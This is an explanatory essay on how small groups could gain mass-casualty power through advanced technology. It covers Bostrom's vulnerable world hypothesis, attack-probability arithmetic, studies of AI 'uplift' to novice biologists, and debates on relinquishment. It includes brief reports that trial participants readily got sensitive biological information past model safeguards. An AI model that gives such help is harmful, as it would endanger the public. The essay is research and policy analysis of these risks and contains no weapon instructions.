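# How to prevent small groups from causing mass harm with advanced technology

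## How a few people could come to threaten millions

So far only governments have had weapons that can kill millions of people. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very difficult and expensive to produce. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group or private person has ever had one.

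A number of philosophers, scientists and technologists expect this barrier to weaken. Many point to biotechnology, because a released pathogen copies itself and the knowledge and equipment for altering one keep getting easier to obtain. They worry about the "empowered individual", a person who, alone or in a small group, can use technology to cause harm on a scale once possible only for states. Ordinary policing is poorly suited to this threat because police mostly catch criminals after the crime, and here a single crime might kill a large part of the population. People disagree sharply about what to do instead, and some proposals would change how everyone lives.

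### Easy nukes

The best-known account of the problem is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the principle behind both reactors and bombs. Physicists learned only later how much scarce material a bomb would need. Bostrom asks what would have happened if they had instead learned that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

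In this imagined history, Szilard cannot keep the secret. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he has to explain why, which spreads the idea. If the US government bans nuclear physics, the researchers who lose their jobs wonder why, and some guess correctly. Scientists abroad discover the method independently. After the first few cities are destroyed, governments may be willing to confiscate glass and batteries, but there is too much of both to collect. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities, give up electricity, and live with informers, police raids and summary execution for anyone who keeps the forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until no one is left who can assemble them.

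The real world avoided this by luck, because nuclear bombs turned out to be hard to make, which nobody could have known in 1933.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, humanity will eventually acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it has first moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

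Bostrom's "semi-anarchic default condition" roughly describes the world today, and he defines it by three features. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. Second, global governance is limited, so there is no dependable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, people have diverse motives. Most pursue things like money, status and comfort, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Even well-run states fail to prevent all murders, but they survive because a murderer usually kills very few people.

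"Devastation" here means any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is about 1.2 billion people today. As a share of the population, it is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. An attack that killed ten million people would be the worst in history but would fall far short of this threshold. A world could therefore be free of Bostrom's vulnerability and still face attacks that most people would go to great lengths to stop.

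Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but holds that the evidence does not justify confidence that it is false. Even if the hypothesis is true, humanity is not necessarily doomed, because the outcome depends on whether the default condition persists.

Bostrom's paper covers several dangers, including weapons that reward whichever state strikes first, but the danger from small groups is what he calls a Type-1 vulnerability. This is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that devastation becomes extremely likely, given limited policing and global governance (the "semi-anarchic default condition") and the few people who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves (the "apocalyptic residual"). The more destructive the technology, the harder it can be to use and still qualify. In a scenario Bostrom calls "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people working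 for a year could build one bulky nuclear device with a yield of a few kilotons. He thinks this might not qualify, because most cities would probably survive, though a rich terrorist organization would become a good deal more dangerous. "Moderately easy bio-doom" does qualify, because the same five people could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions after a single release. Only one group would have to succeed, and Bostrom expects that some group would do so within a few years.

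### The arithmetic

A short calculation shows why rare motives matter so much. Let N be the number of people able to carry out an attack, and let p be the probability that any one of them does so over some fixed period. Each person holds back with probability 1 − p. If they decide independently, all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

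Take p to be one in a million. The last column shows what happens if someone finds a way to halve it.

| People able to attack (N) | Chance that at least one acts | Expected number who act (N × p) | Chance that at least one acts, with p halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.05% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 | 4.9% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 | 39% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 10 | 99.3% |

Among a thousand people, the danger is small, and halving p, the chance that any one person attacks, roughly halves it. Halving p makes little difference among ten million people, because an attack remains almost certain. As the number of people, N, grows, the chance of at least one attack approaches one however small p is, provided p does not shrink as N grows.

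Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual and is beyond deterrence, though he gives no data for this judgement. One in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide. Which column of the table matters more depends on the weapon. With bio-doom, one attacker is enough, so the chance of at least one matters more. Easy nukes would take hundreds of attackers, each destroying a city, so the expected number matters more. These attackers would not need to coordinate or even know of one another, which is why the scenario is still a Type-1 vulnerability.

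The formula relies on several conditions that real life will not meet exactly, including that people act independently. People imitate each other, and Bostrom expects that a first nuclear attack would give people everywhere the idea, which would make later attacks more likely but not the first. A war or a doomsday movement could also push many people toward an attack at the same time. For the same average p, attacks would then come in clusters. The chance of at least one attack would be somewhat lower than the formula gives, but a bad period would bring more of them.

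The table also counts every attempt as a success. If only one attempt in ten works, p effectively falls to one in ten million, and the chance of at least one successful attack drops from 63% to 9.5% with a million capable people. If N then grows to ten million, the chance returns to 63%, so a high failure rate may only delay the danger. The risk also depends on the period that p covers. If p is one in a million per year, a thousand capable people carry a risk of 0.1% in any one year and nearly 10% over a century.

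The most doubtful simplification may be using a single p for everybody. At present, the people who could alter a virus have mostly spent years in training and work alongside colleagues. They might be less likely than a person picked at random to want mass murder, or in some fields more likely. As a technology gets easier to use, the capable group comes to resemble the general population, and whatever protection the training gave disappears. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes that most individual attackers are disturbed people who behave unpredictably, and that the unskilled among them might gain the most from AI that makes killing easier (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). If so, AI could raise N and p together. Any estimate of p should come from the record of real attackers.

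### Why punishment does not solve it

Criminal law relies on the threat of a penalty to deter most people who might profit from a crime. But the threat works only on people who mind the penalty, and an attacker who expects to die in the attack, or is content to go to prison for it, does not. Bostrom concludes that for sufficiently destructive technologies, deterrence would be inadequate even if every culprit were certain to be arrested. Deterrence can still lower p, since it may well stop an extortionist who wants to live to spend the money. However, it cannot push p below the share of people who would attack whatever happened to them, and when N is in the millions, that share includes enough people to cause mass harm.

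In about 2008, the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, published an essay proposing a way around this limit. The essay argues that people willing to kill themselves are unlikely to respond to direct threats, but most of them have helpers, such as passport forgers, messengers, recruiters and people who send money. Many of these helpers would rather go on living undisturbed. The essay therefore recommends that the United States promise to retaliate, by force or otherwise, against anyone whose material support, complicity or gross negligence made a catastrophic attack possible. It also argues that even suicide bombers care about something, such as their political aims or the people close to them, which gives an opponent some leverage over them.

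The proposal has some force against an organization like al-Qaeda, though wider threats could also turn neutral people into enemies. The essay considers this objection but argues that it is outweighed. The proposal has very little force against one person working alone with materials that anyone can buy, because that person has no forger or paymaster to frighten. Easier technology reduces the need for helpers, so this kind of deterrence would weaken just as N was rising.

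### Earlier versions of the worry

The fear that one person could destroy civilization is as old as the atomic bomb. In October 1945 George Orwell, in *You and the Atom Bomb*, recalled a rumour that "some lonely lunatic in a laboratory" might blow up civilization as easily as lighting a firework. By then it was clear that building the bomb took an enormous industrial effort. Orwell thought that ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive tend towards despotism, while cheap and simple weapons give ordinary people a chance. A bomb as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock, he thought, might have plunged the world into barbarism, or it might have ended national sovereignty and the centralized police state. The cheap bomb in Bostrom's story has nearly the opposite effect, since the survivors live under a police state wherever any order remains.

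The next month, the philosopher Bertrand Russell told the House of Lords that atomic bombs were certain to become much more destructive and much cheaper, and asked whether a scientific society could continue to exist or must destroy itself (Hansard, 1945). An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes the speech as arguably an early expression of the vulnerable world hypothesis. The resemblance is only partial, because Russell feared war between states and did not mention lone attackers. He wanted an international body strong enough to keep sole control of atomic energy and so prevent great wars.

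Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that individuals and small groups could misuse genetics, nanotechnology and robotics with knowledge alone. The nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century had required rare materials, protected information or large-scale activity. Joy called the new danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He thought self-replication made it worse, because an engineered organism or a tiny self-copying machine can multiply, whereas a bomb explodes only once.

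The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, calls a lone attacker of this kind a SIMAD, for "single individual, massively destructive". The term comes from "The World Wakes Up", a fictional scenario in the organization's *Science and Technology 2025 Global Scenarios* (2012). The organization's documents date the scenario to either 2002 or 2003. In it, a self-proclaimed Agent of God steals a genetic engineering kit from a university department, modifies a virus using common software, and kills 25 million people over three months in 2021, about a fiftieth of Bostrom's threshold. *SIMAD and Lone Wolf Terrorism Prospects and Potential Strategies*, a later account from the organization, describes a survey of about 50 specialists in late 2013. Asked when a lone attacker might kill 100,000 people or more, half answered after 2075 or never, and the rest gave dates before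 2050.

### What each answer would change

Expected deaths are roughly N × p × s × D, where s is the chance that an attempt succeeds and D is the number of people a successful attack kills. Each proposed solution is meant to lower at least one of these four numbers, so we can sort the solutions by which numbers they target.

Relinquishment, which Joy favoured, means deliberately not developing a dangerous technology, or abandoning it, to keep N at zero. Elite stewardship allows the technology but restricts it to a small, vetted group of states, firms or experts. This keeps N low and, if the vetting works, lowers p within the group. Moral enhancement would improve people's motives or judgement through education or biomedical means, which would affect both p and the diversity of motives in the default condition.

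Universal surveillance drives s towards zero without changing N or p, because police who can see everyone's preparations can step in before an attack. Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a monitoring device. Other writers would give the same task to an automated system, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Sysop" or Ben Goertzel's "AI nanny", which would lower s without depending on human police and might also supply the missing global governance. Widely shared defences, such as better air filtration and earlier detection of outbreaks, reduce both s and D by making harm easier to prevent or absorb. Dispersing humanity across separate, self-sufficient settlements limits D if an attack succeeds, so that no single disaster reaches everyone.

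Bostrom sees only limited promise in relinquishing technologies or changing people's motives. He thinks a general ability to stabilize a vulnerable world would require both much stronger preventive policing and much stronger global governance, though he does not claim that the benefits of either would outweigh its dangers.

Global governance matters even when the attacker is one person, because that person could be in any country. Even if nearly every country closes its laboratories, vets its biologists or monitors its citizens, people in a country that refuses will still have the technology. Bostrom argues that with a pathogen that could kill billions, even one state without reliable safeguards would be too many.

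## How likely such an attack is

Every answer to this problem rests on the assumptions that some people would kill millions if they could and that technology will eventually let them. The evidence for both assumptions is indirect, because no small group has ever killed on this scale. Researchers rely on what would-be attackers have said and tried, and on experiments that test how far beginners get in a laboratory.

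### Who would want to do it

Nobody has counted the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, those who would destroy civilization if they could. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) argues that among eight billion people, at least a handful will almost certainly decide that exterminating humanity would solve their problems. One might be so depressed or traumatized as to want everyone else to die too. Another might have delusions that command the end of the world. This argument makes it likely that the number is above zero, but it doesn't establish the 8,000 or more that Bostrom thinks plausible.

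A group is harder to assemble, because its members usually have to share the aim, and few ideologies make the end of humanity attractive. Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three that could. Some religious believers and cults expect a catastrophe to destroy a corrupt world and make way for a better one. Most are content to wait for it, and the danger comes from those who think they must start it. Some radical environmentalists believe other species can flourish only if humanity disappears. One such group, RISE, wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. Strong negative utilitarianism, a moral theory concerned only with reducing suffering, could imply that ending all human life would be kind. Philosophers have discussed that implication since the 1950s, but Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has adopted the theory.

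An attacker can be dangerous in Bostrom's sense without wanting extinction. Someone who wanted only to bring down industrial society, as the American bomber Ted Kaczynski did, might accept the death of 15% of humanity to do so. Most terrorists, however, want something from the survivors, such as territory or a change of policy, and would gain nothing from a global pandemic that also killed their own supporters.

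The residual may also grow or shrink with circumstances. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković warns against treating it as a fixed list of people and proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalize a significant fraction of its members. The effect is named after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If Ćirković is right, p, the chance that any one capable person attacks, depends partly on how governments behave, and a state that watches everyone to catch attackers might create more of them. But his main illustration is fictional, and the best-known real case, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, arose in a democracy. He could reply that he counts totalitarian ideologies as well as regimes, and that a cult under one leader's absolute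 authority comes close, but such a broad definition would make his claim hard to test.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the record since 1990

Aum had an apocalyptic aim and made a serious effort to achieve it. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the cult had to set off the coming apocalypse and that he would emerge from it as a new Christ. After Aum failed to win seats in the Japanese parliament, it sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and even a device for causing earthquakes. *WMD Terrorism* (Ackerman and Jacome, 2018) recounts that the cult experimented with five biological agents between 1990 and 1995 and failed with all of them, because its strains were not virulent and its methods of spreading them were crude. In March 1995, its members released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 12 or 13 people, depending on the account, and injured more than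 a thousand.

Aum had money, years to work and some members with scientific training, which is more than most violent groups can bring together, so its failure is somewhat reassuring. But it was using the technology of the early 1990s, and it failed because of practical problems that better tools and advice might solve.

The scientist whom US investigators blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters had the expertise and laboratory access that Aum lacked. But the letters did not spread anthrax on a catastrophic scale, and nothing suggests that he wanted to end civilization. The public record contains very few cases that combine extreme motive with high skill, but nobody knows how many there have been, because people who abandon a plot early may leave no trace.

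A University of Maryland database lists 517 cases from 1990 to 2016 in which non-state groups or individuals sought or tried to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Of these, 107 involved biological agents. According to Ackerman and Jacome, no non-state attacker had unequivocally carried out an attack with a weapon of mass destruction, and there was no evidence of a successful mass-casualty attack with a contagious agent.

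This record offers only limited reassurance, as a rough calculation shows. If all 107 biological cases were real attempts, each with a 2.8% chance of success, the chance that all of them would fail was only about 5%, since (1 − 0.028)^107 ≈ 0.05. The chance of success was therefore probably lower than 2.8%. But 107 cases in 27 years is about four a year, and four attempts a year at 2.8% each would still produce a success roughly once every nine years. The record is even less informative than this calculation implies, because many of the cases involved simple poisons such as ricin, which do not spread from person to person and could never have killed millions. Excluding those cases leaves far fewer than 107 failures to learn from.

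Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the likelihood of terrorists causing existential harm is "extremely low", at least in the near to medium term. By existential harm they mean human extinction or a global collapse of civilization, so a pathogen that killed a hundred million people might well not qualify. They base their conclusion mainly on what terrorists are capable of, and they expect that advances in technology could make such harm considerably easier to cause. When an attack requires several kinds of expertise, either one person has to master them all or several experts have to share the aim, and both are rare. A machine that supplied the missing expertise would remove the need to recruit other experts.

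### The argument from hands-on skill

Those who doubt that beginners could make biological weapons often point to tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by practice and find hard to write down. A biologist learns to notice when cells look unhealthy or a result cannot be right, usually by working beside someone more experienced. If an attack requires this kind of skill, published instructions and capable chatbots will not help a beginner much. Making a harmful organism is also only part of an attack. Ackerman and Jacome point out that an attacker would have to obtain the right organism, keep it dangerous during production and transport, and deliver it in conditions that are difficult to control.

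*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for the biosecurity organization SecureBio, objects that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. Jia and colleagues estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and a routine procedure in weeks to months. Learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. They mention the 7,500 students who compete each year in iGEM, a contest in engineering biological systems. Those students have teachers, proper laboratories and willing suppliers, so their success shows that people can learn the skills quickly under good conditions, which a secret attacker would mostly lack.

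### Trials of beginners with and without AI

AI might supply some of the missing expertise. Researchers can test this by giving the same tasks to beginners with AI and beginners with only the internet. They call the difference in performance "uplift".

The uplift is large on tasks that people can do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Ten participants had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and did long coding or problem-solving tasks either with AI or without it. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four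 tests with expert scores. The AI models often scored even higher alone, so the beginners were not using them as effectively as possible. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

Answering hard questions about biology is much easier than making something work in a laboratory. The first hands-on trials were small pilots. In one, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done such work attempted a basic experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, which began in the summer of 2025 with 153 people from around Boston, mostly undergraduates with minimal laboratory experience. For eight weeks they worked alone on five practice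 tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a four-hour course on using AI, but nobody taught them the biology. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety filters, and the people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

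| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Share that forecasters expected to complete the three core tasks | 27% | 12% |
| Share that completed them | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Share that completed one core task, growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same task, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Of the three measured differences, only the one in the last row is statistically significant. The main result is uncertain because only nine people completed the core tasks. By Hong and colleagues' calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made no difference or even slightly lowered the success rate, but a very large benefit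 is unlikely. People with AI got further through the tasks, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The trial also left out some of what a real attacker would have to do, including obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate tasks into one project.

The results support both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult without a mentor, yet more than half of the participants managed it without AI. However, almost no one completed the full sequence. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because video conveys hand skills better than text does.

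Bad advice was part of the problem too. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One task began with a choice of components, which participants could make on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them finished the task, and this 21% success rate suggested poor manual skills. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked, which raises the rate to 41%. That is probably too high for beginners in general, because the people who chose correctly may have been more able. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. They expect newer models to help beginners more, though nobody has yet repeated the trial to test this.

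More recent evidence on beginners is weaker. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which beginners used either the company's Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3, to draw up plans but did no laboratory work. Reflection concludes that neither model materially helps beginners, but the trial cannot establish that because it was a small comparison between two models, and its results were not statistically significant and included a large outlier.

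People with basic university training in biology may be a greater concern than complete beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that they may gain more from AI because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. There are far fewer of them than beginners, but each would have less to learn.

### What the AI companies report

AI companies run similar tests before they release a model. Zhang and colleagues recount that in 2025, Anthropic's trials found that AI help notably improved beginners' performance on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons. This contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. These trials had very few participants, sometimes only eight to ten.

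By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were treating the danger as real for their strongest models. Anthropic assumes that several Claude models, including Mythos 5.1, can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons, according to MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the company's risk assessment. Anthropic thinks Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, would give only limited help, though it is somewhat uncertain. OpenAI rates both versions of GPT-6.2 "High" for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside assessment, found the model highly capable in biology but not distinctly more so than earlier models.

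A company uses these ratings to decide how much protection a model needs, including whether to restrict who can use it. The ratings do not estimate how many people could carry out an attack. Worrying use of a model also does not prove that the user wants to kill. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases, described by Anthropic in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for risky biological research. The cases show that skilled people sometimes use AI for dangerous work, but not that any of them meant harm.

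AI's progress in hacking is easier to measure because testers can let a model attack real software under controlled conditions. Anthropic said Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall hacking ability of any models it had released by then. Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, on almost all the hacking tests the company reported.

Hacking would cause mass death less directly than a pathogen. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider whether terrorists could start a nuclear war by breaking into command systems or by faking signs of an incoming attack. They judge that tricking states into war is highly uncertain to succeed, because it depends on how leaders react and could work only at a moment of great tension. AI could reduce the skill needed to break in without making leaders' reactions more predictable.

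### What experts expect

The Millennium Project's survey on lone attackers was a "Real-Time Delphi", in which participants can see the panel's answers and revise their own. The average date that the 57 experts gave for a lone attacker killing or wounding 100,000 people in a single attack was 2067. But the panel was sharply divided, and self-identified security experts gave much later dates or said it would never happen. The average is a poor summary of such divided views, and it cannot include answers of "never".

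A survey like this can show that informed people disagree and that their disagreement is related to their professions. Nobody can use it to predict when an attack will come, because the experts had no past attacks of that size to learn from and answered years before today's AI models existed.

Experts can also be wrong about events only months away. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results of the Boston trial. Forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Both figures were too high, and so was the benefit they expected from AI. This is a reason to treat forecasts about distant dates with caution, although one trial does not prove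 that experts always exaggerate the danger.

### Whether the danger is growing

The economist Robin Hanson questions whether small groups are becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that many people in technology believe guns, bombs, germs, aircraft and hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, but that he had yet to see data showing such a trend for any of them. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, who studies catastrophic risks, had compared weapons on a theoretical index of lethality. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. However, nuclear weapons were only about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons required large support teams.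 Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small groups could do.

*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) gives reasons to take the hypothesis seriously even without a trend. Nielsen mainly argues that a cheap and ruinous weapon would look absurd until someone understood the science behind it. Admiral William Leahy, the US military chief of staff during the Second World War, insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off, although he had taught physics and chemistry. Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity, so energy accounts for little of the high price of such bombs. To show how a civilization could be vulnerable without suspecting it, he imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and a surface covered in magnesium grains. Fire would be almost unknown there, because carbon dioxide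 smothers ordinary flames. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so once the inhabitants had learned enough chemistry, any of them might start a fire that spread across the planet. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry.

Nielsen disagrees with people who are reassured that nothing of the kind has happened by accident in the Earth's long history. He argues that chance has tried only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas a person who understands the science can search for the dangerous ones directly. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks that most people assume it is false without arguing for that view, and that opinions depend heavily on training. Physicists, chemists and biologists, unlike economists, have often seen simple rules produce astonishing effects. The split in the Millennium Project's panel fits that observation.

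Neither Hanson nor Nielsen can settle how likely an attack is with weapons that depend on unknown science, because past data cannot rule out a discovery that breaks the pattern, and a list of imaginable discoveries does not give a probability. Evidence can tell us more about biotechnology, because its tools improve step by step. If researchers repeated the Boston trial with each new generation of AI models, they would begin to build the kind of data series that Hanson asked for, and would have it before any attack.

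Hanson also worries that government policies designed around an unlikely catastrophe may turn out badly, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. Some unlikely disasters call for more government power and others would result from it, and he thinks weighing these risks against each other may be very hard. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe how a response could backfire. If an engineered pathogen killed many people, though far too few to threaten civilization, frightened governments might halt research in synthetic biology, and scientists would then lack the tools to stop a worse natural pandemic.

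## Giving up dangerous technology

Relinquishment is the only proposed answer that would keep N, the number of people able to attack, at zero, because nobody can use a weapon that hasn't been developed. It requires the states, companies and scientists who would otherwise develop the technology for their own reasons to hold back. They are a much larger and better-equipped group than the potential attackers, whose minds relinquishment does not need to change.

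### Joy's argument

Bill Joy said he began to worry in autumn 1998, when a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil convinced him that intelligent robots might be only decades away. He came to fear genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) as well, because their products could also copy themselves. Misusing any of the three would take only knowledge, which Joy thought much harder to control than uranium. Knowledge needs no mining or refining, anyone can copy it, and nobody can take it back, so control has to come before the discovery.

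Joy doubted there would be an obvious moment to stop. The last step to the atomic bomb was large and hard, but the step to a self-replicating machine might come suddenly, after a series of small advances that each seemed sensible. He also thought that projects become hard to stop once they are under way. The physicists at Los Alamos had started work because they feared a German bomb, yet most continued after Germany surrendered.

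Joy considered defences but rejected them. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, had proposed an immune system for the biosphere that would find and destroy dangerous replicators. Joy objected that such a system could attack the biosphere itself, as in an autoimmune disease. He thought that shields against engineered organisms and robots would be similarly dangerous and come too late. The remaining option he saw was relinquishment, which he described as restricting the development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

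Joy's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which President Nixon announced in 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same. By Joy's account, the government saw that these weapons would take enormous effort to invent but that hostile states and terrorists could then easily duplicate them. A country with excellent laboratories would therefore make itself less safe by inventing them first. This is the best part of Joy's case, because it explains how restraint by a few powerful institutions could protect against small groups. A lone attacker is unlikely to do decades of original research but might well copy someone else's results.

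Joy admitted that compliance would be difficult to check, especially when forbidden work is hard to tell from legitimate work. Inspection would have been fairly simple in 1945, because military and civilian nuclear work were reasonably separate and radioactivity is easy to measure. Even so, the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, was never adopted. By contrast, companies develop biotechnology and robotics for profit in many places at once. Joy expected enforcement to require inspections on an unprecedented scale, new protection for trade secrets, and scientists willing to report their colleagues. He also expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

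### How much to give up

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, accepted most of Joy's account of the dangers but disagreed about how broad the ban should be. He read Joy as wanting to give up entire fields, a narrower demand than that of Ted Kaczynski, the bomber, who wanted to give up all modern technology. Kurzweil thought even giving up entire fields was impossible. Nanotechnology, for example, results from a trend towards smaller components that runs through nearly all of industry, so there is no single project to cancel. He also argued that the benefits and dangers come from the same research, and that a broad ban would push it underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would be the only experts.

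Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained relinquishment", giving up specific dangerous applications while keeping the wider field. One example was a Foresight Institute guideline asking nanotechnologists not to build anything that can copy itself in a natural environment. Another was the broadcast architecture, in which each tiny machine would have to fetch its copying instructions from a secure central server. The operators could then stop the machines from multiplying by withholding the instructions. Kurzweil conceded that this would not work for living things, which carry their own instructions.

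Rules like these can prevent accidents by careful engineers, but an attacker would ignore them. Kurzweil knew this and also wanted regulators, technical defences and computer-assisted police surveillance. He took some comfort from computer viruses, which by his estimate did less than a thousandth as much damage as computers and networks did good. The comparison is weak because we can infer little about the worst case from a low average loss, and because people can restore a computer from a backup.

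The philosopher Max More was more hostile to relinquishment. In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he argued that six billion people would never agree to forgo technologies that offered them medical, material and military advantages. Governments had failed to stop the spread of even nuclear weapons, which are comparatively easy to detect. He called voluntary relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" and thought enforcing it would produce a dystopia. He also argued that partial compliance would be worse than none, because responsible people would have disarmed themselves.

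More also objected that Joy had ignored the harm relinquishment could do. Disease and ageing kill people every day, and the technologies Joy wanted to stop might save many of them. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and might bring an infinite reward. Joy's argument is persuasive only if relinquishment requires little sacrifice and is likely to work, and More thought neither was true. He valued knowledge and progress more than safety, so he said relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved humanity's chances of survival, but few people who fear a pandemic that kills billions would agree.

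Whether More's point about disarmament holds depends on the technology. A country that gives up anthrax weapons loses no protection against anthrax, because that protection comes from vaccines and antibiotics, which it can keep developing. So his criticism doesn't apply to the American renunciation of such weapons, but it would apply to giving up genetic engineering as a whole, since vaccine makers use it too.

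Bostrom's position is close to Kurzweil's. Stopping all technological development would require almost all inventors to stop working, and he thinks that success would itself be an existential catastrophe because humanity would stagnate forever. But he thinks it makes sense to give up some particularly dangerous lines of work. His example is laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that could make bomb material with less energy or in a smaller plant. He thinks the benefit, slightly cheaper nuclear power, would hardly make up for that risk.

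Bostrom calls the general policy differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. It can help even if people will eventually invent everything that is possible, because the order of inventions still matters. A vaccine is worth much more if it arrives five years before an engineered disease than five years after. For the policy to work, people need some idea in advance of which inventions are dangerous. Bostrom therefore gives the balls in his urn of inventions different textures that hint at their colour. He also accepts that delay won't solve the problem if destroying remains easier than protecting however far technology advances.

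### Why bans tend to break down

Giving up a dangerous technology becomes less attractive as more people do it. Suppose a technology would earn $20 billion a year, shared equally among the companies that sell it. With 20 sellers, each earns $1 billion. If 19 of them honour a ban, the one that breaks it earns the whole $20 billion. Weapons can work the same way, since a state gains more from a weapon that its rivals lack. Because the others face the same temptation, each side may also break the ban out of fear, even if it would prefer that everyone comply.

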